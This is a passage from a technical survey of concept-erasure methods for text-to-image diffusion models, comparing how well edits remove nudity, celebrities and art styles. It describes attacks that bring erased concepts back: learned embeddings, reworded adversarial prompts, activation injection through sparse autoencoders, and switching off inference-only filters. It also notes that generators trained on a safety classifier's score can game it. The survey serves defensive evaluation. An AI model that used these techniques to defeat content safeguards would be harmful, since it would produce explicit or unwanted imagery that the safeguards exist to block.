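The two methods' total counts differed by only one detection, which is too small a difference to be meaningful, so VCE did not beat CRE, which needs no training pairs, on that measure. But VCE cut the combined count for female breasts and genitals from 79 to 6, while CRE cut it only to 37. Most of VCE's remaining detections were in the "other" group, which probably includes milder exposure. VCE therefore looks considerably safer on the content that matters most, though this rests on small counts from one detector. Han and colleagues also reported no measure of harmless image quality for the nudity model, so its effect on harmless images is unknown.

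VCE also reduced detections on FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model, from 605 to 190. EraseAnything, a method designed for that type of model, reduced them to 199. VCE again did better on female body parts, with 35 detections to EraseAnything's 48. But it removed only 69% of all detections, compared with 83% on LlamaGen.

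## Checking whether the picture itself is gone

Most of the tests described so far reword a prompt and check whether the erased concept comes back. A model can pass them and still be able to draw the concept if the edit only broke the link between certain words and the picture. This matters most for public models, because anyone with the weights can steer generation by means other than a written prompt.

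In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) call a broken connection between prompt and concept "guidance-based avoidance" and a lost ability to draw the concept "destruction-based removal". To tell the two apart, they edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 with several erasure methods and tested the edited models with more than ordinary prompts. One test used learned embeddings, which are vectors fitted to pictures of the concept instead of computed from words. In another, the original model drew the first 10 of 50 steps of an image and the edited model finished it.

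The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept, as a percentage averaged over ten objects and three art styles. The last column shows how often it recognised unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned embedding | Finishing an image | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
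| ESD, other layers | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

Gradient ascent trains the model to be worse at drawing the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO alternates between searching for inputs that bring the concept back and training the model against them.

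These methods perform about the same on ordinary prompts but differ widely on the other tests. The most resistant methods also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. Gradient ascent and task vectors presumably need pictures of the concept to train on, so they are closer to visually defined methods than UCE or ESD are. But STEREO, which searches for adversarial text inputs, did about as well as task vectors on learned embeddings and as badly as gradient ascent on unrelated concepts. Robustness here may come from how heavily a method changes the model, whether or not it uses pictures.

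In 2026, tests that use no text recovered erased concepts from many models edited with methods that define the concept in words. Xiang and colleagues, who devised such tests, published VisualErase in October 2026 as a way to pass them.

### From a picture to its edited counterpart

Like DUO, VisualErase trains on pairs of pictures, but its pairs match more closely. For nudity, NudeNet marks the exposed areas of a picture and an image model paints clothes over them. VisualErase then restores the source pixels everywhere else, so the two pictures are identical outside the edited area. To erase a celebrity, the same approach replaces only the celebrity's face with an invented person's. A painting style covers the whole picture, so the counterpart is a realistic version of the same scene, guided by the outlines and depth of the original.

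DUO teaches the model to prefer one picture to the other. VisualErase instead calculates the exact noise estimate that would turn the noisy source picture into its counterpart:

target = (noisy source latent − α × counterpart latent) / σ

Here α multiplies the picture and σ multiplies the noise in the noisy latent. This α is the square root of the α in earlier formulas. Suppose α is 0.8, σ is 0.6, and one number in the latent is 1.0 for the source and 0.2 for the counterpart. With noise of 0.5, the noisy source value is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. The target is (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.6, or about 1.57. A network that predicts 1.57 will estimate the clean value as (1.1 − 0.6 × 1.57) / 0.8, which is the counterpart's 0.2. SafeGen's formula only approximates this target.

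The program applies the target twice at every training step, once with the source picture's prompt and once with an empty prompt, and weights both equally. This is useful because guidance scales the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions. If both are 1.57, their difference is zero and the combined prediction is 1.57 at any guidance scale. SafeGen trains only the unconditional prediction.

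A retention loss protects everything else:

retention loss = ‖edited model's estimate − original model's estimate‖²

Both models receive a noisy version of the counterpart, with either the source prompt or an empty one, chosen at random. Given a noisy image of a clothed person, the edited model should respond as it did before training. Because the counterparts also serve this purpose, the method needs no separate collection of harmless pictures. The two losses might conflict at high noise levels, where a nude figure and a clothed one look nearly the same, but when Xiang and colleagues tested retention on Van Gogh's style, it did not weaken the erasure.

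### Erasing nudity with 109 pairs

For nudity, Xiang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 109 pairs. They compared the result with other edited models on the text-free test and on attacks that use prompts or embeddings. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for the text-free test and for UnlearnDiffAtk, which alters the wording of prompts.

| Method | Text-free test | UnlearnDiffAtk | FID | CLIP score |
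|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 42.4 | 39.8 | 14.0 | 26.6 |
| ESD | 39.0 | 5.6 | 13.6 | 25.6 |
| UCE | 41.5 | 7.7 | 14.3 | 26.4 |
| MACE | 43.2 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 24.2 |
| AdvUnlearn | 44.9 | 0.7 | 15.4 | 24.1 |
| STEREO | 47.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 | 25.3 |
| VisualErase | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.5 | 26.6 |

The other methods made nudity much harder to recover by rewording a prompt, but they barely changed the text-free rate. STEREO's text-free rate is higher than the unedited model's, but the rates are consistent with a set of 118 cases, so the difference would be only about six images. VisualErase reduced both rates to zero. Its FID is 1.5 points worse than the unedited model's, and its CLIP score is unchanged.

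The zero rate depends partly on a strict definition of success. To avoid NudeNet's false alarms, Xiang and colleagues combined it with LlavaGuard and counted an image only if explicit anatomy was recognisable. They set the thresholds on 83 labelled images, where the combined judge raised no false alarms but missed 4 of the 19 explicit images. If recovery were common, a judge that misses about a fifth of explicit images would still probably find at least one among 118. With NudeNet as the only judge, the text-free rate was 19.5% for VisualErase, 97.5% for STEREO and 100% for the unedited model. The exact rate is uncertain, but VisualErase has a large advantage under either judge.

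The edited model sometimes draws clothes and sometimes a blurred or censored-looking patch, even though every counterpart in training showed a clothed person. Both count as successes, as they did in the tests of SafeGen, although nobody would want the images with patches.

The result of zero may be slightly too favorable for another reason. The final version trains only the tenth of the weights outside cross-attention that the training losses affect most. Xiang and colleagues compared this choice with five others, apparently on the same test cases, and the text-free rates for those five ranged from 0% to 6.8%. The final version's rate might be above zero on new test cases.

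The same group designed both VisualErase and the text-free test, and no other group has repeated the comparison yet. The comparison also leaves out SafeGen and DUO, so it can't show whether VisualErase improves on earlier methods that train on pairs of pictures, or whether those methods would also pass the test.

The method was nearly as effective on a celebrity's face. With 50 pairs for Taylor Swift, the text-free rate fell from 100% to 6%, while the rate with STEREO was 94%.

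### Training with an empty prompt

An ablation on Van Gogh's style shows which part of the method is responsible for its effect. It used 1,000 pairs, made by pairing each of 100 source pictures with ten realistic counterparts.

| Training | Text-free test, % | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 76 | 14.0 |
| Source prompt only | 66 | 16.0 |
| Empty prompt only | 2 | 25.3 |
| Both prompts | 0 | 22.0 |
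| Both prompts and retention loss | 0 | 14.7 |

When the training used only the source prompt, the model remained about as vulnerable as models edited with ESD (60%) or MACE (72%). It had trained on the same pictures as the other versions. This is good evidence for the concern that an edit trained on pictures can come to depend on the captions that accompany them. Adding the empty prompt almost eliminated recovery, and the retention loss then repaired most of the damage to harmless images. (The difference between 2% and 0% is a single case out of 50.)

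DUO always trains with the prompt that produced the unsafe picture, so its edit might fail a test that uses no text prompt. SafeGen, which trains with only an empty prompt, might do better.

However, the ablation tests the model without text, which is much like training it with an empty prompt, so it would be surprising if that training did not help. Xiang and colleagues do not report how each version handles reworded prompts. Their full method resisted all six prompt and embedding attacks on Van Gogh's style, but STEREO did almost as well, with a 4% success rate for one attack and zero for the rest. The ablation therefore leaves open whether training with an empty prompt also helps with unfamiliar wording.

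SafeGen left open whether the pictures or the choice of layers matters more. To address this, a further comparison kept VisualErase's pictures and losses fixed and changed only which layers were trained.

| Layers trained | Text-free test, % | UnlearnDiffAtk, % | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values in cross-attention | 46 | 2 | 21.1 |
| All of cross-attention | 2 | 0 | 17.4 |
| Self-attention | 0 | 6 | 14.2 |
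| Both kinds of attention | 0 | 0 | 14.7 |

Training only the keys and values, which process the prompt, left Van Gogh's style recoverable in nearly half the cases, even though the training signal came from pictures. The choice of layers matters, at least for this style. Training only the self-attention layers worked very well, which supports SafeGen's choice to train them, though 3 of 50 reworded prompts still brought the style back.

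FID may understate the damage such edits do. STEREO's FID for Van Gogh was 15.8, fairly close to the unedited model's 14.0, but in Lu and colleagues' tests the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of STEREO's images. Xiang and colleagues report no comparable measure for VisualErase, so its good FID does not show that it avoids the trade-off.

### Learned embeddings

Independent groups have also tested inputs other than prompts, although not on VisualErase. The benchmark *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, December 2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler on ten everyday categories, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Receler trains small additions to the model against adversarial prompts. An object detector checked whether each image contained the erased object.

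An ordinary use of learned embeddings is to fit them to a few photographs of a pet or a product so that a model can draw it. The benchmark fitted embeddings to pictures of the erased objects, with access to either the edited model's weights or only the original model. The table shows the percentage of images that contained the object.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
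| Ring-A-Bell prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Embedding fitted to the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Embedding fitted to the edited model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |

The unedited model drew the object for 96.1% of ordinary prompts. Models edited with ESD and UCE drew it almost as often when given an embedding fitted to the edited model. Receler's training against adversarial prompts protected it completely from Ring-A-Bell but only partly from learned embeddings. This fits the idea that training on more text inputs mainly protects against inputs of the same kind.

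A company that keeps its weights private faces less risk, because the embeddings fitted to the original model were much less effective. The higher figures apply to models whose weights are public.

The averages hide large differences between objects. Embeddings fitted to the edited Receler model brought back dogs in 92% of images and birds in 18%. An object's visual variety may explain some of this difference. Cars were the hardest category to erase, even for ordinary prompts, and Weng and colleagues suggest that this is because cars vary so much in appearance.

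The benchmark also started generation from latents derived from pictures of the object. In the least favourable condition, the object appeared in more than 92% of images for all three methods. This is weaker evidence that the model retains the concept, because such a latent already carries information about the picture, and a model might use it to reproduce an object it couldn't generate from scratch.

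Weng and colleagues propose a defence that works during generation. It uses the original model's cross-attention to find the part of the latent that corresponds to the erased object and replaces that part with fresh noise. In the same condition, this lowered the rate for ESD from 92.9% to 35.1%. Anyone running the model on their own computer could skip this step.

Visually defined methods might resist learned embeddings better, since an embedding fitted to pictures is no help if the model can no longer draw them, but the evidence is thin. Xiang and colleagues report that learned embeddings had a 0% success rate against VisualErase's nudity edit, compared with 46.5% against ESD and only 3.5% against the unedited model. Because the unedited model can draw nudity, a low score on this test is not good evidence of erasure. In their Van Gogh test, which is easier to interpret, the success rate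 was 60% for the unedited model, 44% for AdvUnlearn and 0% for VisualErase.

### What sparse autoencoders can bring back

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (November 2026), Shi, Wei and colleagues changed the edited model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while an image forms. They did not change the prompt or the weights.

Their audit uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a set of activations as a combination of a few features from a large collection. The researchers trained them on the original model, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog on the same pavement. They then looked for features that responded to the concept in the original model but less so in the edited one.

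For each combination of concept and method, the audit takes 30 of these features and adds the original model's values for them to the edited model's activations, using scenes that played no part in choosing the features. As a control, it assigns the same values to randomly chosen features. The researchers counted a concept as recovered if the share of images in which a detector found it was at least 20 percentage points higher with the chosen features than with the random ones, and the scores also passed a statistical test.

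The study covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 11 of the 78 combinations, the edit suppressed the concept in too few scenes, leaving little to audit. The audit recovered the concept in 40 of the other 67: 26 of the 28 involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving art styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

For nudity, the detector found the concept in these percentages of images:

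| Method | Chosen features | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, cross-attention layers | 71 | 6 |
| ESD, other layers | 48 | 0 |
| UCE | 59 | 5 |
| SPEED | 74 | 0 |
| MACE | 77 | 0 |

In the versions tested, all of these methods except the second version of ESD change only cross-attention, so it is not very surprising that the rest of the network can still draw nudity when it receives the right internal signal. The 48% for the second version of ESD is more informative because that edit changed the image layers themselves.

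These figures are probably too high. Shi and colleagues ran each audit with two rules for choosing where to intervene, and the table reports the better result. One rule alone recovered 22 of the 67 combinations, and the other recovered 37. The researchers also made some design choices after seeing test results, and they call this part of the study exploratory.

The researchers therefore repeated the audit of cats erased with UCE, using new scenes and fixing every setting in advance. The earlier detection rate had been 76%. In the repeat, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the chosen features and in none with random features. With the same cutoff, it found a cat in only 21 of 48 images from the original model, so the intervention restored about a third of the original ability. The gain was less than the 20 points they had required before.

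Human judgments were more favourable to the audit. Three raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 sampled images from the cat audit with the chosen features, and in 2 of 20 with random ones. The detector sometimes errs in the other direction by rewarding fragments, as some images in the wider study contained cat fur but no cat.

A recovery is harder to interpret, because the added values come from the original model. In one check, the researchers took a model from which ESD had erased cats and applied the cat features to prompts that asked for a dog. A detector found cats in 29 of 40 images, compared with 3 of 40 for random features, so the intervention can evidently introduce a cat that nobody requested. The audit therefore shows that the edited network can still turn a "cat" signal into a picture, but not that it can still produce the signal itself. Applying the same features to a model that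 had never seen a cat would help to distinguish what the network retained from what the features supplied, but such a model would be expensive to train.

None of the audits covers SafeGen, DUO or VisualErase. VisualErase would be especially useful to test because it trains the network to turn a partly formed unsafe picture into a safe one, which might also block a signal added inside the network. It is also unclear how far the findings apply to newer models. In a small pilot on FLUX.1-schnell, with one dog breed and one erasure method, the chosen features brought the breed back in 11 of 48 images and random features in 8.

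## Defining the concept by an embedding region or a classifier

SafeGen, DUO and VisualErase learn from individual pictures, so the edit may miss unsafe content that looks different from those pictures. A boundary around a region of an embedding space, or one set by a classifier, might cover more because it also applies to cases nobody collected. Someone still has to choose the words or pictures that determine where the boundary lies.

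Several of these methods are inference-only. They act while the model generates an image and leave its weights unchanged, so anyone with a downloaded copy of the model can switch them off.

### Removing an unsafe direction

The simplest region is a single direction. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for nudity and one for the presence of a person. The word "nude" usually implies a person, so its embedding u might be (0.8, 0.6). A program can remove that direction from a prompt's embedding p with a projection:

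projected p = p − (p · u) × u

The dot product p · u measures how far the prompt points along u. The table compares this with removing a direction that contains only nudity.

| Prompt | Original | After removing (0.8, 0.6) | After removing (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a nude woman | (1, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) | (0, 1) |
| a clothed woman | (0, 1) | (−0.48, 0.64) | (0, 1) |

Removing the direction of the keyword "nude" removes the nudity but also most of the person, and it removes about a third of the person from a harmless prompt. Removing a pure nudity direction would avoid this damage, but keywords rarely have a single meaning. Each extra keyword can also remove another direction. In two dimensions, removing a second keyword that pointed in a different direction would leave nothing. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so each removed direction is a much smaller share of the space.

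*SAFREE* works only at inference and builds its embedding region from words. In *Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shin, Na and colleagues (2025) ran it with 17 phrases for nudity, including "sexual orientation", which is not an unsafe subject in itself.

To limit the damage, SAFREE changes only the words that seem to make the prompt unsafe. It leaves out each word in turn, averages the vectors of the others, and measures how far that average is from the unsafe region. If leaving out a word moves the average unusually far from the region, SAFREE treats that word as a trigger. It projects the trigger's vector off the unsafe region, then back into the space spanned by the prompt's embeddings, so that the image network receives input similar to what it was trained on. The second projection can restore some of what the first removed.

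Finding the trigger words may matter more than the projection. In an ablation, replacing the words' vectors with an empty one gave an attack success rate of 43.0% on Prompting4Debugging, a set of adversarial prompts, compared with 41.7% for the projection. On MMA-Diffusion, the rate was 51.2% with the empty vector and 59.7% with the projection. The projection did better on harmless images, with an FID of 36.5 compared with 37.6 (lower is better).

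The full method also dampens some coarse features of the image as it forms. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it reduced the rate on Prompting4Debugging from 98.7% to 38.4% and barely changed the CLIP score on everyday captions (31.3 to 31.1). Generating an image took 9.85 seconds, compared with 6.78 for a model edited with ESD.

In an experiment on artistic styles, SAFREE removed some harmless meaning along with its target. When it was used to remove Van Gogh's style, GPT-4o's recognition of that style fell from 95% of images to 35%. GPT-4o's accuracy on the other artists' styles also fell, from 95% to 85%.

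### Moving the region inside the text encoder

In *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models* (NeurIPS 2025), Ahn and Jung retrain the text encoder to map unsafe prompts to safe embeddings. Their method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), defines its embedding region from the text of 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts.

For each unsafe prompt, the program finds the safe prompt whose vector is least similar. Even these safe vectors have a positive similarity to the vector for "nudity", probably because all text embeddings have much in common. The program therefore subtracts a multiple of the "nudity" direction from each safe vector and uses the result as the target.

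Three losses then train the encoder. One moves unsafe prompts to their targets, another keeps safe prompts where they were, and the third gives "nudity" the same vector as an empty prompt. The loss for safe prompts constrains those that resemble "nudity" less than those that are clearly safe. The weaker constraint makes sense for ambiguous requests, but it could also let harmless prompts about swimwear or classical sculpture shift.

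TEA matches an explicit prompt with a clothed version of the same scene. DES deliberately picks an unrelated target, so the user gets a safe picture that isn't a version of what they asked for. In one of Ahn and Jung's examples, an adversarial prompt produced a painting of a fox.

DES gives strong protection after 90 seconds of training. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, detections of exposed body parts on the I2P prompts fell from 851 to 16, and the average attack success rate over four sets of adversarial prompts fell from 78.0% to 0.5%. FID improved from 16.57 to 15.44, while the CLIP score fell from 26.46 to 25.52. On FLUX.1, the average attack success rate fell from 56.4% to 8.9% (9.47% in the abstract). Attacks designed against the edited encoder succeeded more often, and UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 18.3% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

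To cover other kinds of unsafe content, Ahn and Jung added 8,931 prompt pairs about violence and illegal activity and replaced "nudity" in the third loss with "nudity, blood, politics". Q16, the classifier for inappropriate images, then flagged 1.9% of images instead of 30.1%. But giving "politics" the meaning of an empty prompt could make harmless pictures of elections or parliaments worse.

### Several regions for a broad concept

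One direction may be enough for a cartoon character, but not for a concept as varied as violence. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, therefore represent each broad concept with 16 directions, which they call prototypes. Their method is inference-only, and its regions come from images:

1. Templates supply 400 prompts for the concept, each with a counterpart that omits the concept but keeps the rest.
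2. Stable Diffusion generates four images from every prompt, using the same starting noise for both members of a pair.
3. CLIP's image encoder turns the images into embeddings, and the program subtracts each safe one from each unsafe one. This gives 16 differences per pair of prompts, or 6,400 in total.
4. A clustering algorithm sorts the differences into 16 groups. The average of each group is a prototype.

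Stable Diffusion takes text, so the program then searches for a short sequence of text vectors whose CLIP embedding points in the same direction as the prototype. The sequence need not correspond to real words. During generation, the method finds the prototype closest to the user's prompt and subtracts its effect:

combined prediction = unconditional + 7.5 × (conditional − unconditional) − β × (prototype − unconditional)

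In the earlier guidance example, predictions of 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it combined to give 0.95. If the prototype's prediction is 0.28 and β is 5, the result falls to 0.95 − 5 × (0.28 − 0.20) = 0.55.

On I2P, Q16 flagged 5.2% of the edited model's images, compared with 35.6% of the unedited model's. For violent prompts, the share fell from 40.1% to 5.8%, so the method seems to handle broad concepts. It also worked on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where the attack success rate on Prompting4Debugging fell from 72% to 9%.

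Cai and colleagues varied the number of prototypes from 1 to 128. For sexual content, increasing it to 16 reduced detections but also lowered the CLIP score. With 32 or more, the CLIP score recovered much of that loss and detections stayed fairly low, so 16 is not obviously the best choice.

Although the prototypes come from images, the method acts only if the prompt's text embedding is similar enough to one of them, so an unusual phrasing could avoid the protection. *SafeRedir* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with a classifier that takes the half-finished latent as input as well as the prompt's embedding. When the classifier detects unsafe content, a second network shifts the vectors of the relevant words towards a safe region. SafeRedir is also inference-only, as is Kil and colleagues' method, which checks when an image starts to resemble the concept and where in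 the picture this happens, then steers only that area.

### A region from inside the image network

Text embeddings stay the same throughout generation, but the output of a cross-attention layer depends on both the prompt and the image as it forms. In *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Subspaces in Diffusion Models*, Moon, Jun and colleagues (2026) tested whether regions built from these outputs recognise a concept in more phrasings.

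They took six short prompts for each concept and built one region from the text embeddings and another from the cross-attention outputs. They then trained the same simple classifier on each and tested it on new, more varied prompts. The cross-attention classifier detected about five times as many of the prompts that expressed the concept. This is direct evidence that a partly visual region can generalize better to new wording, although the test used artistic styles, characters and celebrities, not unsafe content.

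Their editing method, CASE, removes the region from the cross-attention weights permanently. It can also protect a second region that harmless concepts need:

edited vector = x − P_unsafe × (x − P_safe × x)

P_unsafe and P_safe project a vector onto the unsafe and safe regions. In the two-dimensional example, protecting the "person" direction would leave the clothed woman's vector unchanged at (0, 1), but the nude woman's would become (0.36, 0.52), which still contains some nudity. Protecting a harmless meaning can therefore leave part of an unsafe one in place.

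Moon and colleagues did not protect any concepts when removing nudity. The share of test prompts that produced nudity fell from 37.7% to 1.6%, but a score for preserving nearby harmless concepts also fell, from 0.609 to 0.402. FID barely reflected this loss, rising only from 13.20 to 14.32.

The table shows attack success rates for nudity before and after each method, in per cent.

| Method | Source of the region | Inference-only? | Ring-A-Bell | Prompting4Debugging |
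|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFREE | Keywords | Yes | 83.1 → 11.4 | 98.7 → 38.4 |
| DES | Pairs of prompts | No | 98.1 → 0.9 | 94.9 → 0.7 |
| Prototypes | Generated images | Yes | 71.3 → 6.7 | 91.3 → 14.5 |
| CASE | Cross-attention outputs | No | 73.1 → 2.7 | – |

The results in each row come from the researchers who proposed the method, and their test set-ups differ. Still, DES had the lowest rates even though its region was made entirely from words. A visual region is evidently not needed to resist these attacks, at least when the edit changes the text encoder.

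### When a model no longer responds to the words

SLD steers away from a written description of unsafe content, so it works only if the model responds to that description. For example, if "nudity" raises a prediction from 0.20 to 0.30 in the original model but only to 0.21 after an edit, SLD can subtract only 0.01 instead of 0.10, even if other inputs can still produce nudity.

In November 2025, Shin and colleagues compared written negative prompts with an embedding learned from pictures, using models edited with DUO. They used 77 explicit images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 for nudity and 150 images for violence. They fitted the embedding to the edited model in about 15 minutes with Concept Inversion, the technique that Park and colleagues used to attack DUO. Shin and colleagues instead used the embedding to replace the written phrases in SLD or SAFREE.

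The table gives results for a fairly weak DUO edit (β = 1,000). "Blocked" is the share of test prompts that produced no detected nudity or violence. "Similarity" is how closely the edited model's images match those of the original model.

| Method | Nudity blocked, % | Similarity | Violence blocked, % | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUO alone | 71.6 | 0.77 | 61.3 | 0.82 |
| With SLD, written phrases | 71.6 | 0.74 | 76.0 | 0.78 |
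| With SLD, learned embedding | 98.9 | 0.63 | 88.0 | 0.69 |
| With SAFREE, written phrases | 68.4 | 0.67 | 79.3 | 0.73 |
| With SAFREE, learned embedding | 95.8 | 0.59 | 94.7 | 0.68 |

The written phrases had no effect on nudity or made results slightly worse, but they did help with violence. A weak DUO edit combined with SLD blocked about as much violence as a stronger DUO edit alone (76.0% versus 75.3%), and its images stayed closer to the original model's (0.78 versus 0.63).

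The learned embeddings blocked more in both tests but changed the images more. Strengthening the DUO edit by lowering β gives part of the same gain. At β = 2,000, DUO with SLD and a learned embedding blocked 93.7% of nudity prompts at a similarity of 0.71, while DUO alone at β = 500 blocked 92.6% at 0.70, a difference of one image across 95 prompts. But DUO alone blocked no more than 92.6% at any of its four settings, while learned embeddings reached 98.9% and 100%.

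An embedding learned on one DUO model also worked on the other DUO models, and it produced unsafe images when given to the original model. DUO evidently leaves part of the original connection between text vectors and unsafe images intact. Adding a learned embedding only at inference does not change the weights, so this connection remains in them.

### How a classifier's score trains a generator

A classifier replaces the region with a score. Training the generator can use the gradient of this score, which measures how a small change in the image would change the score.

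In the earlier noising example, a noise estimate of 0.5 gave a clean value of 1.0. Suppose the unsafe score rises by 0.4 for each unit increase in the clean value. Raising the noise estimate by 0.1 lowers the clean value by 0.075 (0.1 × 0.6 / 0.8) and the score by 0.03. Training therefore adjusts the weights to raise the estimate. An inference-only method can use the same gradient to adjust the latent without changing the weights.

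*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) applied this kind of training with a classifier for unsafe images. After training, the prompt "swimsuit" produced swimsuits laid flat, whereas before it had mostly produced people wearing them. The new images are safer by the classifier's standard, but they don't help a user who wants a picture of a swimmer.

Reinforcement learning needs the score but not its gradient. The model generates images, and training makes the denoising steps that led to high-scoring images more likely. In ForceForget, Han and Li use a weighted sum of two image classifier scores as the reward, with a positive weight on "Neutral" and a negative weight on "Porn". The erasure prompts contain just four general terms ("nudity", "sexual", "naked" and "erotic"), so words still determine which images the model learns from.

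*SafeDiffusion-R1* computes its reward from CLIP embeddings instead of using a dedicated safety classifier. It subtracts the average text embedding of unsafe descriptions from that of safe descriptions to get a safety direction. If a prompt's embedding points away from this direction, the method shifts it towards safety before comparing it with the image.

Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, the second of which measures safety. An unsafe prompt has the embedding (0.8, −0.6), and the program adds half of the safety direction (0, 1). After rescaling to length one, the embedding becomes about (0.99, −0.12).

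| Image | Embedding | Match with original prompt | Match with shifted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Clothed | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.99 |

The shifted prompt gives the clothed image a higher reward than the nude one, which the original prompt would have favored. For several images from the same prompt, training subtracts the average reward from each image's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. Two images with rewards of 0.6 and 0.8 would get −1 and +1. If every image gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

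With about 1,900 prompts for nudity and 7,100 harmless ones, this training reduced NudeNet's detections on I2P from 646 to 31. Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether images contain the requested objects in the right arrangement, rose from 42.1% to 47.8%. The harmless training prompts resembled GenEval's, but training on nudity prompts alone still raised accuracy to 44.1%. FID on everyday captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, while ESD's FID was 40.73. The researchers attribute the increase in FID mainly to training on generated images.

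### Letting a classifier control each step

*Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* keeps the generator frozen and trains a small controller to guide it during inference. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the controller acts at every fifth step of 50 and sets how strongly to suppress unsafe content, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A written description of unsafe content supplies the direction to suppress, and an image-based score guides how strongly to suppress it. The method subtracts only changes that the user's prompt and the unsafe description both produce. If the prompt raises a number by 0.10 and the unsafe description raises it by 0.06, the method subtracts 0.06 multiplied by the chosen strength and a fixed factor. If they change the number in opposite directions, the method subtracts nothing.

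On adversarial prompts, the controller reduced the share of images that the detectors flagged from 49% to 17%, compared with 20% for SAFREE. On ordinary unsafe prompts, the detectors flagged 21% of images for both methods. The paper also reports 19% for the controller on what appears to be the same ordinary test, so differences of two or three points mean little.

The controller's advantage is much clearer when the threat arises after generation has begun. In one test, the researchers replaced a harmless prompt with an unsafe one halfway through and disturbed the latent. The share of images flagged was 72% for the unedited model, 68% for SAFREE and 33% for the controller. A method that checks only the prompt at the start cannot respond to this change.

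### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

A diffusion model can also classify images itself. A program adds noise to an image and has the model estimate that noise once with each prompt. If the error is 0.10 with "church" and 0.14 with "building", "church" describes the image better.

*SDErasure* (Miao, Fang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses such a classifier to choose which denoising steps to focus on. The researchers found that each concept depends on a small number of steps, so they concentrate the training there. At those steps, the edited model learns either to match the noise estimates for a harmless replacement concept or to move away from those for the unwanted one. Further losses protect the early steps and other concepts. They report that FID fell from 9.51 to 6.74, presumably compared with an earlier method.

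This avoids the need for a separate detector, but the model recognises the concept through prompts, so its definition still depends on words.

*Inference Time Concept Removal Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (ICML 2026) presents a similar approach that requires no training. At each step, the method uses the model's own noise predictions to estimate how strongly the unwanted concept is present, then applies just enough negative guidance to reach a chosen limit.

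### When the score is wrong

A generator trained on a classifier's score can learn the classifier's mistakes. *Comprehensive Assessment and Analysis for NSFW Content Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion models* (2025) compared several classifiers with human labels and found that people and classifiers interpreted images differently and were not equally permissive. The swimsuit example, where training removed the people along with the content the classifier flagged, shows one possible consequence. Failing to detect unsafe content is a more dangerous error. Qu and colleagues found that classifiers often miss nudity in artistic styles, so a model could get a high reward by making an explicit image more painterly.

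Two versions of SafeDiffusion-R1 show how much the choice of judge matters. One defined the reward with both safe and unsafe descriptions, and the other with only unsafe ones. The Q16 columns give the percentage of images Q16 flagged.

| Model | Body parts detected by NudeNet | Q16, all categories | Q16, sexual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 646 | 48.9 | 60.2 |
| Safe and unsafe descriptions | 31 | 18.1 | 11.6 |
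| Unsafe descriptions only | 15 | 33.4 | 27.2 |

The last version is the safest according to NudeNet, but on sexual prompts Q16 flags more than twice as many of its images as it does for the other version. NudeNet detects particular body parts and Q16 classifies the whole picture, so both results could be accurate. The abstract reports 15 detections and 18.07% of images flagged, but these results come from different versions.

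A model can also score well by producing bad images. In another SafeDiffusion-R1 test, a reward that only penalised resemblance to unsafe descriptions reduced the average unsafe score from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 90.9 to 167.5 and the CLIP score fell from 27.1 to 23.3. The shifted-prompt reward achieved a lower unsafe score of 0.002, with an FID of 98.5. The controller had a milder version of this problem. Without its final reward, which includes image quality and how well the image matches the prompt, the number of images flagged as unsafe was nearly as low, but FID was 18.43 instead of 15.76.

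These results show that a safety score alone is a poor training target. They do not show that a generator has learned to hide explicit content from its classifier. To establish that, people would have to examine images that the classifier had passed. Testing with a classifier not used in training is a partial substitute, and the controller was tested this way with Q16.

The small probe that scores the latent normally missed 4% of unsafe cases. Its miss rate rose only to 6% on images steered by the controller, but to 17% under an attack designed against the probe and controller together. Under that attack, Q16 flagged 35% of the finished images, compared with 28% under an attack that did not target the probe.

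## Independent tests with new wordings and other languages

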